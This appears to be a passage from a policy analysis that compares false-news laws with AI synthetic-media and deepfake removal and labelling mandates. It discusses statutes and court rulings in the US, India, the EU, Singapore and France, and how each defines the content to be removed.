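# What false-news laws teach about requiring AI platforms to detect and remove synthetic media

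## The laws being compared and what each requires

A false-news law punishes, corrects, blocks or removes online content because it is false or misleading. Fewer than one in five countries had such a law in 2016. *Lawful but Awful* (Chesterman, 2025) attributes the worldwide rush to legislate that followed partly to the Brexit referendum, the election of Donald Trump and allegations that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had manipulated voters through social media. It also cites the Covid-19 pandemic and the arrival of generative AI.

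A newer group of laws deals with synthetic media, meaning images, audio or video made or substantially altered by AI. Lawmakers worry most about deepfakes, synthetic media that realistically shows a real person doing or saying something they didn't. Some of these laws place duties on hosts, the services that store or display what their users post, such as social networks, forums and video sites. Others apply to developers, the companies or groups that build or offer the AI systems used to make the media.

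### Four kinds of law

The oldest approach is to prosecute whoever wrote or shared the false news. Egypt, for example, amended its criminal code in the late 1990s to prohibit disclosing false or tendentious news that damages public or national interests. Under such a provision, the service that carried the news may have no duty.

Under Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019, a minister can order a correction to a statement of fact if the minister considers the statement false and considers action to be in the public interest. The correction, typically a link to a government website, appears with the original statement, which usually stays online.

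A removal law requires hosts to take down unlawful content, whether it is unlawful because it is false or for another reason. The best-studied example is Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG), which set large social networks deadlines for handling complaints, backed by fines. Most removal laws rely on notice and removal, in which the host must act only after someone reports a specific item. A detection duty also requires the host to search for prohibited content without waiting for a report. Critics of both approaches fear overremoval, in which hosts take down lawful content because of the law or fear of its penalties. One common safeguard is the counter-notice, a formal reply that lets the person who posted an item contest its removal.

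Transparency and labelling duties leave the content up and give the viewer information about it. China's 2023 rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for synthetic media, are an early example. Labelling laws often require a provenance mark, which is a watermark or signed metadata that records how a file was made.

Statutes often combine these tools, but most provisions are punishments. In *The Global Spread of Misinformation Laws*, Bradshaw, Lim and Haque (2025) sorted the provisions of laws from 80 countries into jail terms, fines, content controls and administrative duties such as transparency requirements or media licensing. Their counts add up to 186 provisions, of which 132 are jail terms or fines. Another 32 are content controls, which include both removal and forced correction, and democracies passed only four of those. A drafter who wants to know how a removal duty works in a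 democracy therefore has few cases to study and will often return to Germany's.

The laws also differ in whom they punish, which the table does not show. Bradshaw and colleagues note that in autocracies, jail terms and fines often fall on individuals and journalists who post on social media, and seldom on company executives. The liberal democracies in their data, and some other Western countries, aimed such penalties at executives of social media companies or at people who knowingly interfere in elections for a foreign government.

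### How the laws spread

Chesterman and three student researchers searched for relevant national laws in all 193 UN member states, from 1995 to the end of 2023, and found 151. In 2016 the running total was 45 laws in 37 states. By 2023, 102 states had at least one.

Less free countries tended to legislate first, judged by Freedom House's scores for political rights and civil liberties. Poorer countries did too, though Chesterman calls that correlation weak at best. Internet access does not seem to have driven the timing, and if anything the early adopters had less of it. Much of the early growth in these laws was in Africa and Asia. In the UN's group of Western European and other Western states, only the United States and Australia had a relevant law in 2016, but fourteen states did by 2023, the steepest recent rise of any region. The pandemic prompted more laws concerned with public health,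 which rose from 11 in 2019 to 33 in 2020. Governments later repealed at least eight of them.

The less free countries also tended to give their authorities more power. Chesterman scored each country's laws out of 20, with half the points for the people and organisations covered and half for the means of enforcement. A law earned five points for covering people who shared a falsehood innocently, four for a power to imprison, two for a power to order removal and one for a power to order corrections. China, Kyrgyzstan, Singapore, Syria, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates all reached the maximum. The weights are a matter of judgement, and the scores don't measure how often authorities use their powers, so Singapore and Syria can get the same score while differing a great deal in practice.

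Chesterman states that he studied "law in the books", the texts that legislatures adopted, and did not try to measure implementation or effect. His figures show that governments wanted to act, and roughly how, but not whether any of the 151 laws reduced the amount of false information online.

The count of 151 includes laws that do not ban falsehood. Some target "mal-information", which may be true but is used to cause harm. Another, Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996, mainly protects hosts from liability for what their users post. The dataset excludes EU legislation because it covers only national laws. It also excludes general laws on defamation, obscenity and incitement, even where prosecutors apply them online. Keyword searches will have missed some statutes in languages other than English.

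Bradshaw and colleagues looked for new or amended laws against false information online in 177 countries between 2010 and 2022. They found that 16 countries passed such a law between 2010 and 2015, and 75 did from 2016 to 2022. Their totals differ from Chesterman's because the two counts use different periods and definitions, but both show the same acceleration after 2016.

Chesterman reads the trend as a growing and now global acceptance that some legislation is necessary. Bradshaw and colleagues differ slightly, pointing out that false information is far too old to explain a sudden wave of lawmaking. They reviewed 57 studies of why such laws appeared and what followed. Of these, 25 cited governments' desire to control information, and 26 cited revelations about harm on the platforms. The motive matters to a drafter because some of the recorded abuse of false-news laws probably reflects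 what those governments wanted from them. A similar law might have different results under another government, though it would be rash to count on that.

### The synthetic-media mandates in December 2026

The United States' TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, covers intimate-image abuse, the sharing of sexual images of a person without consent, whether the images are real or synthetic. Its criminal penalties for people who publish such images applied immediately, while hosts had a year to prepare for their duties. According to National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026), those duties apply to services open to the public that mainly provide a forum for users' content, and to services that regularly publish intimate images without consent.

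The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the host duties. The FTC (2026) wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, X, Reddit and Discord, the week before the duties took effect, and on the day they did, it opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests. The FTC's *TIDA Stakeholder Letter* puts the possible civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. A September 23 consumer alert, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), still directed people to the website once 48 hours had passed without a removal.

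A second American measure, the NO FAKES bill, would reach much further, but it is not law. It would give every individual a property right in their own voice and visual likeness, which they could license to others. It covers cloned singing voices as well as sexual images. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that online platforms would have to remove unlicensed deepfakes, and S&P Global (2026) adds that a platform would be liable for hosting a replica if it knows that the person shown did not consent. The May 20, 2026 version is the bill's fourth in about three years. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) identifies a new counter-notice procedure as the most significant change, since open-internet groups had criticised earlier drafts for giving the person who posted an item no formal way to contest its removal.

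That version got further than its predecessors. It cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously on June 18, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's office's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). On September 30, Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

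India has the shortest deadline of the group. Its Information Technology Rules, amended in February 2026, give social media companies three hours to remove unlawful content after a valid notice from the government or a court, down from 36. *India Cuts Social Media Content Removal Deadline From 36 Hours To 3* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the rules also require clear labels and traceable metadata on AI-generated content that is otherwise permissible. The three-hour limit applies to official removal notices for any kind of unlawful content, although the government presents it partly as a response to deepfakes.

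| Law | Status | What it covers | Who must act | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Host duties in force since May 19, 2026 | Intimate images shared without consent, real or synthetic | Hosts open to the public | Within 48 hours of a valid request |
| US NO FAKES bill | Proposed | Unlicensed digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness | Hosts; people and companies that distribute replicas | After notice |
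| India, IT Rules | In force, amended February 2026 | Unlawful content of any kind; labels on permitted synthetic media | Hosts | Removal within 3 hours of a government or court notice |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Adopted 2024; original start date August 2, 2026 | Marking of synthetic media; disclosure of deepfakes | Developers; those who use AI to make deepfakes | Disclosure by the viewer's first exposure |
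| EU Digital Services Act | In force for all hosts since February 2024 | Content illegal under EU or national law | Hosts, with extra duties for the largest | "Timely" decision on a notice; no fixed hours |
| UK Online Safety Act 2023 | Illegal-content duties in force since March 2025 | Illegal content, including intimate-image abuse | Hosts and search services | Hosts "swiftly" once aware, in the 2023 text |
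| China, labelling measures | In force since September 1, 2025 | Visible labels and metadata on AI-generated content | Developers and hosts | When a service generates or distributes the content |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force since January 22, 2026 | Labels on generative AI output, including deepfakes | Developers and businesses that offer AI services | When the user receives the output |

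The European, British, Chinese and South Korean rows give the duties as first adopted. Later amendments may have changed a date or added a deadline, so anyone relying on one of these rows should check the consolidated text. This is especially important for the AI Act, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to give AI systems already on the market more time to comply with the marking duty.

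The laws in the table impose two kinds of obligation, labelling and removal. The AI Act's Article 50 and the Chinese and South Korean rules mainly concern labelling, and a deepfake that complies with them can stay online. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, the Digital Services Act and the British act concern removal, but none of them makes removal depend on whether the content is synthetic. India's rules cover both labelling and removal. The Digital Services Act does not define disinformation, as Chesterman observes, and it limits its measures on harmful but legal content to the largest platforms and search engines.

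The American and Indian deadlines start only when a request or an order arrives, so both are notice-and-removal rules. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a host that receives a valid request must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. Matching copies of a reported item is a much narrower task than recognising a new deepfake, so a drafter should not treat this duty as a precedent for requiring platforms to detect new deepfakes.

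### Truth, artificiality and consent

The older false-news laws require somebody to decide whether a claim is true. The newer labelling laws require a decision about whether a file is artificial, while the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the NO FAKES bill depend chiefly on whether the person shown consented.

The three tests give different results in ordinary cases. If someone posts genuine footage of a riot with a caption that gives the wrong city and year, a false-news law might apply because the post is false, but a labelling rule would not, since the footage isn't synthetic. If a comedian clones a president's voice for an obvious parody, a labelling rule might apply because the audio is artificial, but a false-news law would not, since no sensible listener would take it as a claim of fact. If someone posts a sexual deepfake of a private person with a prominent, accurate label saying that AI made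 it, viewers may not be deceived, but the victim is still harmed, and only the consent test captures that harm.

Each test also requires different evidence. Whether a claim is true depends on facts about the world, which may be in dispute or may change after the decision. Whether media is synthetic depends on how the file was made and altered. Under a consent test, the person shown usually knows whether they consented and the host usually does not, so that person's complaint carries more weight than a stranger's complaint about a false claim. Findings about officials who misjudged truth, or who called inconvenient reports false, therefore do not apply directly to a law limited to intimate images.

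Much of the evidence on removal comes from Germany's NetzDG, which required large networks to remove content that already broke listed provisions of the criminal code, such as those on incitement to hatred, threats and the use of symbols of banned organisations. A few of the listed offences, including malicious defamation, involve false statements, but none makes a statement unlawful merely because it is untrue. The German experience therefore helps show how hosts respond to complaints, deadlines and fines, but it provides very little evidence on whether a ministry or a company can judge truth.

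The distinction narrows again when a deepfake mandate targets political deception. Under a rule against "misleading" synthetic video of candidates, someone must decide what a video implies and whether that implication is false, and that person may work for a government with an interest in the answer. The record of false-news laws is directly relevant to such a mandate, including the record in countries whose politics the drafter would rather not be compared with.

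## Defining what must be removed

Drafters can define the content that hosts must remove as false, as artificial, as showing someone without their consent, or as causing a specific harm such as fraud. Whichever definition the law uses, the host's moderators have to apply it to reported posts, usually with little information beyond the post and the complaint.

### What a moderator has to establish

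When a law targets falsity, moderators must decide what a post asserts and whether that is false. A video without a caption may not assert anything. The evidence on a disputed claim is outside the post, in official records or in reporting that may not exist yet. Moderators will take down true claims that an authority disputes and leave up falsehoods that nobody has checked. They will also misjudge jokes, because most jokes are false if taken literally.

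A moderator enforcing a law against artificial media must decide whether AI made or altered a file, but need not judge whether its content is true. A provenance mark can show AI's involvement if the file still carries one. Otherwise the moderator depends on the uploader's word or on a detection tool, which makes errors. The moderator must also decide whether AI changed enough of the file for the law to apply. Ordinary editing programs now routinely use AI, so a law without a threshold for alteration covers much harmless material.

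A consent definition covers posts that show an identifiable person who did not agree to them. The complaint itself provides much of the evidence, provided that the complainant is the person shown. Some complainants will be impostors, and some will have agreed to publication and changed their minds. The larger risk is that the rule covers too much speech. A consent rule for intimate images threatens little lawful speech, because few people have a legitimate reason to publish sexual images of someone who objects. Extending the rule to every kind of likeness would let politicians block mockery, since they seldom agree to it.

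A harm definition lists the harms that justify removal, and the moderator judges whether a post causes or will probably cause one. Sometimes the evidence is in the post itself, such as a payment link beside a cloned celebrity's voice, or the wrong date for an election. Damage to a candidate's chances is much harder to judge, because it depends on how thousands of voters react. A short list of concrete harms reduces the guesswork but misses any harm the drafter didn't foresee.

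Most statutes combine these elements. Each extra element narrows the law, which helps protect lawful speech but gives the moderator one more thing to establish. Intent is especially awkward to add to a removal duty because a host can rarely tell why somebody posted a video.

### How false-news laws worded the target

Many false-news laws leave the central term undefined. *Most "Fake News" Legislation Risks Doing More Harm Than Good* (Center for News, Technology & Innovation, 2024) examined the texts of 32 "fake news" policies proposed or enacted in 31 countries between 2020 and 2023. Only seven explicitly defined fake or false news, and four of those tried to separate deliberate falsehood from honest error. Fourteen clearly gave a government body the authority to decide what is false. The other 18 were vague or silent, which in the centre's view leaves the decision to the government by default.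 Twenty of the 32 policies provided for imprisonment.

Of the 32 texts behind these figures, 19 date from 2020 and 13 deal specifically with Covid-19, so many of the drafters were working in an emergency. Some were bills that had not passed. The coders relied on machine translation for 13 policies and counted a term as defined only if the text defined it explicitly. A statute can describe an offence quite closely without defining "fake news". Botswana's Covid regulations, for example, punish statements made with the intention to deceive about the disease, a person's infection status or the government's response.

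Other countries tried to narrow their definitions of false news by adding a harm, but they defined the harm very loosely. Greece's law covers false news that could worry or frighten the public, or undermine trust in the economy, national defence or public health. Hungary's covers untrue or misrepresented facts about a public danger that could cause disturbance or unrest. Accurate news of a bank failure or an epidemic also causes concern and fear, so the harm clause excludes very little. Whether a report is illegal then depends almost entirely on who decides if it is false. Officials have used such loose wording against critics and journalists, and they could use a similarly worded deepfake law in the same way.

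An Indian court has ruled on almost exactly this problem. In April 2023 the central government amended its Information Technology Rules to cover information about its own business that an official fact-check unit identified as "fake or false or misleading". Hosts had to make reasonable efforts to keep such information off their services, and a host that ignored the unit's findings risked losing its legal immunity for what users posted. The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and others challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court. Two judges reached opposite conclusions in January 2024, and a third, Justice A.S. Chandurkar, decided against the government that September.

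Chandurkar found the three adjectives vague and overbroad because the rules did not define them. Users could not predict what the unit would object to, and hosts had good reason to remove anything doubtful rather than risk losing their immunity. He also held that the rule went beyond the grounds on which India's constitution allows the state to restrict speech, which do not include falsity by itself. Justice Neela Gokhale, who would have upheld the rule, thought the words' ordinary meaning was clear enough and that the rule did not restrict satire or criticism.

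Moderators would face the same uncertainty that divided the judges. "Misleading" is probably the worst of the three words, since a true statement can mislead. India's February 2026 amendment avoids part of this difficulty by basing its labelling duty on how the content was made. A law elsewhere that covered "misleading synthetic media" would again require moderators to decide what is misleading.

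### California's two election laws

Election deepfake laws are the main test of whether a legislature can define a synthetic falsehood precisely enough to satisfy a court. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of the toughest, both from California, on September 17, 2024. AB 2655 placed duties on large platforms, while AB 2839 applied mainly to people who distributed deepfakes.

AB 2655 required platforms to remove "materially deceptive" content in the period close to an election if a user reported it. The Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes* gives the deadline as 72 hours. According to MediaPost's *California Deep Fake Law Struck Down*, the law covered anything that portrayed candidates as saying something they didn't say and was reasonably likely to harm their reputations or chances of winning. Courthouse News reported that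 it also covered deceptive content about election officials and elected officers. The law required labels on some posts that platforms could leave up, and it exempted satire and parody.

X Corp. and the video site Rumble sued, as did several people and organisations that make political satire. In August 2025 Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled that Section 230, the federal liability shield for hosts, overrides the state law. The court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) bars California from enforcing the law against X and Rumble and leaves their free-speech claims undecided. In the court's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), California then agreed not to enforce the law against any other host, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, unless an appeals court vacates the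 judgment.

The ruling against AB 2655 rested on Section 230, not on how California defined a deepfake. A state law with a much better definition would probably have failed too if it made hosts liable for their users' posts. Congress can make exceptions to Section 230, and legislatures in other countries are not bound by it, so the ruling gives these lawmakers little guidance on which definition to choose.

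AB 2839 is more instructive because Mendez examined its wording. The law applied from 120 days before an election until 60 days after it. It covered digitally created or altered audio and visual media that "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". To be covered, the media also had to show a candidate or official doing or saying something they hadn't, in a way reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Other provisions covered false depictions of election officials, ballots and voting machines that were reasonably likely to undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received the content could sue for damages, even if the defendant had only republished it. Candidates could publish deepfakes of themselves, and satirists could publish parodies, if they attached a prescribed disclaimer.

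In *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech. American law has long allowed the state to punish some falsehoods, including defamation and fraud, but AB 2839 went well beyond both. Fraud requires that somebody relied on the lie or suffered an injury, whereas AB 2839 required only that harm be likely. The law also discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished deepfakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one.

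A law that restricts political speech because of its content must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available. Mendez agreed that protecting elections is a compelling interest, but held that California had less restrictive options, such as relying on existing laws against defamation and invasion of privacy, paying for public education or encouraging fact-checking.

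He also found the law too vague, and his reasoning applies in any legal system. Suppose a satirical AI video shows a candidate calling for open borders. It might please her supporters and offend everyone else, so nobody can say in advance whether it will harm her prospects. The case had begun with a parody advertisement in which the YouTuber Christopher Kohls used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. At the hearing, the state's own lawyer would not take a position on whether AB 2839 covered that video, and a moderator with a queue of reports would be unlikely to find the question easier.

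The judgment protects only Kohls and the two other plaintiffs, the satirical site The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert. But its reasoning applies more broadly, and a California official who enforced the law against someone else could expect the same arguments.

### The states' case and the objections to it

California had evidence for its concern. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, voters received robocalls, allegedly from President Biden, that encouraged them not to vote. An expert for the state testified that political deepfakes can change how people vote, keep some from voting and damage trust in the result. The expert also called them "sticky" and said they spread too quickly for governments to counteract. If that is right, a correction published after the election does little good.

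The state also argued that it had targeted only media that purports to be an authentic record of real events, and that lies meant to manipulate voters cause a legally recognisable harm. A spokesperson for Newsom told Fortune (2024) that the laws preserved free speech and that satire "remains alive and well in California".

The plaintiffs' expert responded by pointing to two fact-checking tools that already operate at scale, X's chatbot Grok and Community Notes, the corrections that X users write and rate. This evidence is fairly thin, because it shows that people use the tools without showing whether a correction reaches voters before they vote. But under strict scrutiny the state carries the burden of proof, and Mendez found that California had offered no substantial evidence that the milder methods would fail. The same record might have produced a different result in a country where courts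 weigh free speech against other interests more evenly.

Mendez suggested that California could narrow the law to cover only falsehoods that actually interfere with voting or intimidate voters, or demonstrably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting. The state could also let only candidates who were harmed sue.

A year later, in August 2026, a federal appeals court ruled on a law close to the first two suggestions. The Minnesota statute prohibits people from spreading information within 60 days of an election if they know it is materially false and intend it to stop someone from voting. The Minnesota Voters Alliance wanted to keep arguing that felons still under supervision cannot vote, although state law lets them. The Eighth Circuit sided with the group. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, Judge Stras (2026) rejected the claim that the statute was vague,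 holding that words such as "impede" have ordinary meanings that people can understand. But he held that the statute failed strict scrutiny, reasoning that Minnesota had the name and contact details of every felon under supervision and could have told them their rights.

So in the United States, a law may still fail even if it clearly defines the banned speech and requires both knowledge that the speech is false and an intention to keep people from voting. The speech in that case concerned a point of law on which the group had an arguable position. A state would have a stronger case against an AI clone of an official announcing the wrong polling date, but Stras's preference for answering false speech with true speech would still be an obstacle.

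Other states have done no better with broad wording. Hawaii's Act 191 banned distributing deceptive media in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate "or changing the voting behavior of voters" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). Every campaign advertisement aims to change voters' behaviour. A federal judge struck the law down in January 2026, and *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (Calvert, 2026) calls it an overly broad response. In September another federal judge stopped Montana from enforcing its law on AI campaign advertisements against one political committee and its organiser (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, 2026).

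### Minnesota's undecided case

Minnesota's 2023 election deepfake law, which is separate from its statute on false voting information, remains in force. It punishes people who share certain deepfakes but does not require hosts to remove anything. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reprints the text, which uses nearly every element a drafter could choose to define the offense. The item must be "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it" shows speech or conduct that never happened. The person sharing it must know, or have reason to know, that it is a deepfake, and must share it within 90 days before an election, without the consent of the person depicted, and with the intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. A 2024 amendment added periods around party conventions and absentee voting. A candidate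 who breaks the law forfeits the nomination or office.

Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator. Kohls had labelled his Harris video as parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without the label, and Franson reshared Musk's post. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit refused to suspend the law while the case continues. It held that Kohls lacked standing (a sufficient injury of his own to sue over) because a video labelled as parody is not a deepfake under the statute. Franson had standing because her unlabelled repost was arguably a crime, but she had waited sixteen months to sue over a law she had voted for.

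The court did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, and the suit X filed in April 2025 has not settled the question either. In December 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino dismissed X's claim under Section 230 because X had not shown that it distributes deepfakes to influence elections, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. X then amended its complaint, and Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that the state has asked the judge to dismiss the new version too. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a page Kohls's lawyers have since updated, reports that the Eighth Circuit refused a rehearing and that their case is on hold for possible coordination with X's.

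Provinzino's ruling shows why it is hard to turn a criminal law of this kind into a removal duty. X says it leaves users to correct deepfakes and takes little part itself, and the judge concluded that the company is indifferent to why users post them. Hosts will nearly always escape a duty that depends on their own intent, but if it depends on the user's intent, moderators will have to guess why the user posted the deepfake.

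Minnesota has also lost one of the two expert declarations it submitted to show that more speech cannot counteract deepfakes. The declaration cited a journal article that ChatGPT had invented, and Provinzino struck out the whole declaration. The law's prospects look worse since Stras's opinion of August 2026, which confirms that strict scrutiny applies to any regulation of false political speech in the circuit. Minnesota can still argue that fabricating a real person's speech without consent is closer to impersonation than to a false opinion about the law. A supporter of AB 2839 made a similar comparison in California, but conceded that the statute covered more than the impersonation laws did.

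### Exceptions for satire and parody

These laws treated jokes in different ways. AB 2655 exempted satire and parody but left moderators to decide what counted as satire. AB 2839 exempted them only if they carried a disclaimer. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that the required text would fill the screen in many videos and "would kill the joke". A smaller disclaimer would not have saved the provision. Judge Mendez pointed out that, without the rest of the law, the state would be requiring labels on jokes but not on serious deception.

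The EU's AI Act is more lenient. As adopted in 2024, Article 50 lets the maker of an evidently satirical or artistic deepfake disclose the use of AI in a way that does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work.

Minnesota's statute contains no exception, and the Eighth Circuit protected Kohls by reading the definition as if the label were part of the video. His lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected to this reading in their petition for a rehearing. They argued that the ban depends only on how realistic the video is, and that the word "parody" appeared in the title, not in the video. Their worry is understandable, because a satirist who relies on the court's reading cannot be sure that a future court will adopt it.

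The ruling also creates a technical problem for hosts. Kohls's upload is lawful and Franson's repost of the same video may be a crime, but software that finds copies of a removed file would treat them alike. Copy matching suits intimate images much better, because a woman who did not agree to the first upload has almost never agreed to the second. A drafter who wants to cover political deepfakes should have the moderator judge each post as a viewer sees it, with its title and caption, and should not automatically extend the duty to copies.

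### Six hard cases

The table applies each definition to the same posts to show how they differ. The falsity definition covers posts that convey a false statement of fact, and the artificial-origin definition covers media that AI made or substantially altered. The consent definition covers realistic AI replicas of an identifiable person who did not agree to them. The harm definition covers only fraud, intimate-image abuse and false information about how to vote.

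| Post | Falsity | Artificial origin | Lack of consent | Specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled parody of a candidate | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dubbed but accurate speech | No | Yes | Only if the speaker did not agree | No |
| Real video with a false caption | Yes | No | No | Only if the caption causes a listed harm |
| AI-sharpened news photograph | Only if the sharpening changed what the picture shows | Depends on the threshold | Usually no | No |
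| Synthetic nude of a private person | Only if presented as real | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloned voice in a scam | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A labelled parody of a candidate is exempt from a rule against false media only while it keeps its label. A rule that requires the consent of the person depicted covers the parody with or without the label, since the candidate has no reason to agree to it.

A dubbed speech is hard to classify. Suppose a campaign uses AI to release an accurate Spanish version of its candidate's speech, in the candidate's own voice. Some viewers may wrongly conclude that the candidate speaks Spanish. Now suppose a rival group makes the same video because it thinks Spanish speakers will dislike the speech. Read literally, Minnesota's law could cover the rival's version, because the candidate never spoke those words in Spanish and did not consent, and the group wants to influence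 the election. No court has ruled on such a case. A moderator needs the original recording and someone who knows both languages to confirm that the dub is accurate.

A law that applies only to media made or altered with AI does not cover genuine footage with a false caption. For example, someone could post a real video of a locked polling station from an earlier election and claim it shows today's vote. The harm definition covers that post, because the caption may keep people at home, but it would not cover a false caption on footage of a riot. A legislature that passes a deepfake mandate should therefore not expect it to remove these simpler kinds of deception.

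Whether a definition covers the sharpened photograph depends almost entirely on the word "substantially". A sharpening tool fills in detail that the camera did not record. Usually this does not affect the news being reported, but if the tool makes a blurred phone look like a gun, the photograph conveys a falsehood that nobody intended. The AI Act addresses the ordinary case by exempting tools from its marking duty if they only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. A moderator applying a similar threshold would want to compare the photograph with the original, which perhaps only the photographer has.

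A definition based on falsity works worst for synthetic nudes, because an honest label is enough to escape it. A realism requirement like Minnesota's has a similar gap, because a crude fake that fools nobody can still humiliate the person it shows. Definitions based on consent or harm cover both kinds of image, and the complainant can supply most of what the moderator needs. A guest on MPR News (2026) considered such laws easier to defend in American courts than California's restrictions on political speech. However, a federal appeals court has temporarily blocked Minnesota's separate ban on AI-generated fake nudes, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

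All four definitions cover a cloned voice used in a scam, but some work better than others in practice. If the law accepts complaints only from the person imitated, an advertisement that uses a celebrity's voice to promote a fake investment may stay up for a long time, because the celebrity may never hear it. A definition based on harm lets the defrauded customer complain as well, and a link to a fake trading site is often better evidence than anything in the audio.

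A definition that requires both a lack of consent and a harm from a short list would cover the synthetic nude and the scam but not the parody, the dub or the photograph. It would also leave up most election deepfakes, except those that misinform people about how to vote. That is roughly the broadest definition the courts might allow an American state, and it may be too broad. A legislature elsewhere may have more room, but if it adds "harm to a candidate's reputation" to the list, moderators will have to answer the question that California's lawyer declined to answer about the Harris video.

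## Choosing who decides, and how governments have used the power

Even when a law carefully defines the content that must be removed, someone has to decide whether a particular post fits the definition. Existing laws give that job to ministers, police officers, electoral authorities, judges or the hosts themselves. The usual argument for choosing an official is speed, but critics usually object that officials often have an interest in the outcome, because many of the posts they review are about the government.

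| Decider | Example | How a case starts | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Singapore, false-news law of 2019 | A minister finds a false statement of fact | No court step before the order | To the minister, then the High Court |
| Judge | France, election law of 2018 | A prosecutor, candidate, party or other interested person applies | Ruling within 48 hours | Appeal court, within another 48 hours |
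| Electoral authority | Brazil, Superior Electoral Court | Complaint during a campaign | Removal within one or two hours of a ruling (2022 rules) | Supreme Court, on constitutional questions |
| Police or ministry official | India, Information Technology Rules | An official sends the host a notice | Removal within 3 hours | None specific to the user, who can petition a High Court |
| Host | Meta's review of government requests | A government, court or member of the public reports a post | No fixed time | The host's own procedure, where it offers one |

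### A minister: Singapore

Under Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA), a minister who finds a statement false and considers it in the public interest to act instructs the POFMA Office, part of the national media regulator, to issue a direction. The direction can require the recipient to publish a correction notice or take the statement down. Ministers can also direct the host of a post to attach the notice or block the post for users in Singapore.

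A recipient who disagrees must first ask the minister to change or cancel the direction. If the minister refuses, the recipient can appeal to the High Court, and the government has said that a case can reach a judge about nine days after the request to the minister. The direction normally stays in force in the meantime. The judge may set it aside on only three grounds: the recipient did not communicate the statement in Singapore, the statement is true or is not a statement of fact, or compliance is technically impossible. The judge cannot set it aside for failing to serve the public interest, so an appeal is unlikely to succeed against a minister who corrects an opponent's minor error and ignores an ally's larger one.

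Ministers have used the Act in dozens of cases. The first four, in November and December 2019, all involved opposition politicians, an opposition party or a critic of the government. A minister said this was a coincidence. The first direction required an opposition politician to add a government rebuttal to a post that questioned the governance of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds. Later directions went to a wider range of people, and many concerned Covid-19. Appeals have seldom succeeded. In October 2021, the Court of Appeal ruled on challenges by the Singapore Democratic Party and a news site, The Online Citizen, and upheld the directions except for part of one.

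The government mainly defends the Act by arguing that a correction leaves the original visible, so readers can compare the two versions and decide for themselves. It also says that the Act does not apply to opinion, criticism, satire or parody. The first argument has some merit, because anyone can still read and check a true statement that a minister has wrongly corrected, whereas a wrongful removal hides the evidence of the mistake. But this protection depends on ministers choosing corrections and on recipients complying. In February 2020, after the States Times Review page on Facebook refused to carry the notices, the government ordered Facebook to block the page in Singapore.

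In a survey of false-news laws for the Center for International Media Assistance, Gabrielle Lim and Samantha Bradshaw object that under the Act a minister decides what is false and a court considers the question only afterwards. They also recall that Singapore's Media Literacy Council, a government body, labelled satire as fake news in a 2019 Facebook graphic and had to apologise.

Singapore does not leave election deepfakes to ministers. Under POFMA, senior civil servants take over the ministers' powers during an election period. A separate 2024 law bans realistic digital fakes of candidates from the day the election is called until the polls close, and lets the returning officer, who runs the election, order their removal. A drafter who cites Singapore as a precedent for ministerial orders should mention this exception, because it covers the content most deepfake mandates address. Corrections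 do not remedy the harm done by intimate images.

### A judge: France

France's law of December 2018 against the manipulation of information applies in roughly the three months before a national or European election. A prosecutor, a candidate, a party or anyone else with a legal interest can ask a judge in Paris to stop the spread of a false claim. The judge must rule within 48 hours and can order hosts to take any necessary and proportionate measure.

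A claim meets the conditions only if it is inaccurate or misleading, is likely to distort the vote, and is being spread deliberately, on a massive scale, by artificial or automated means. The Constitutional Council, which reviewed the law before it took effect, added that both the falsity and the danger to the vote must be obvious. It also excluded opinions, parody and mere exaggeration.

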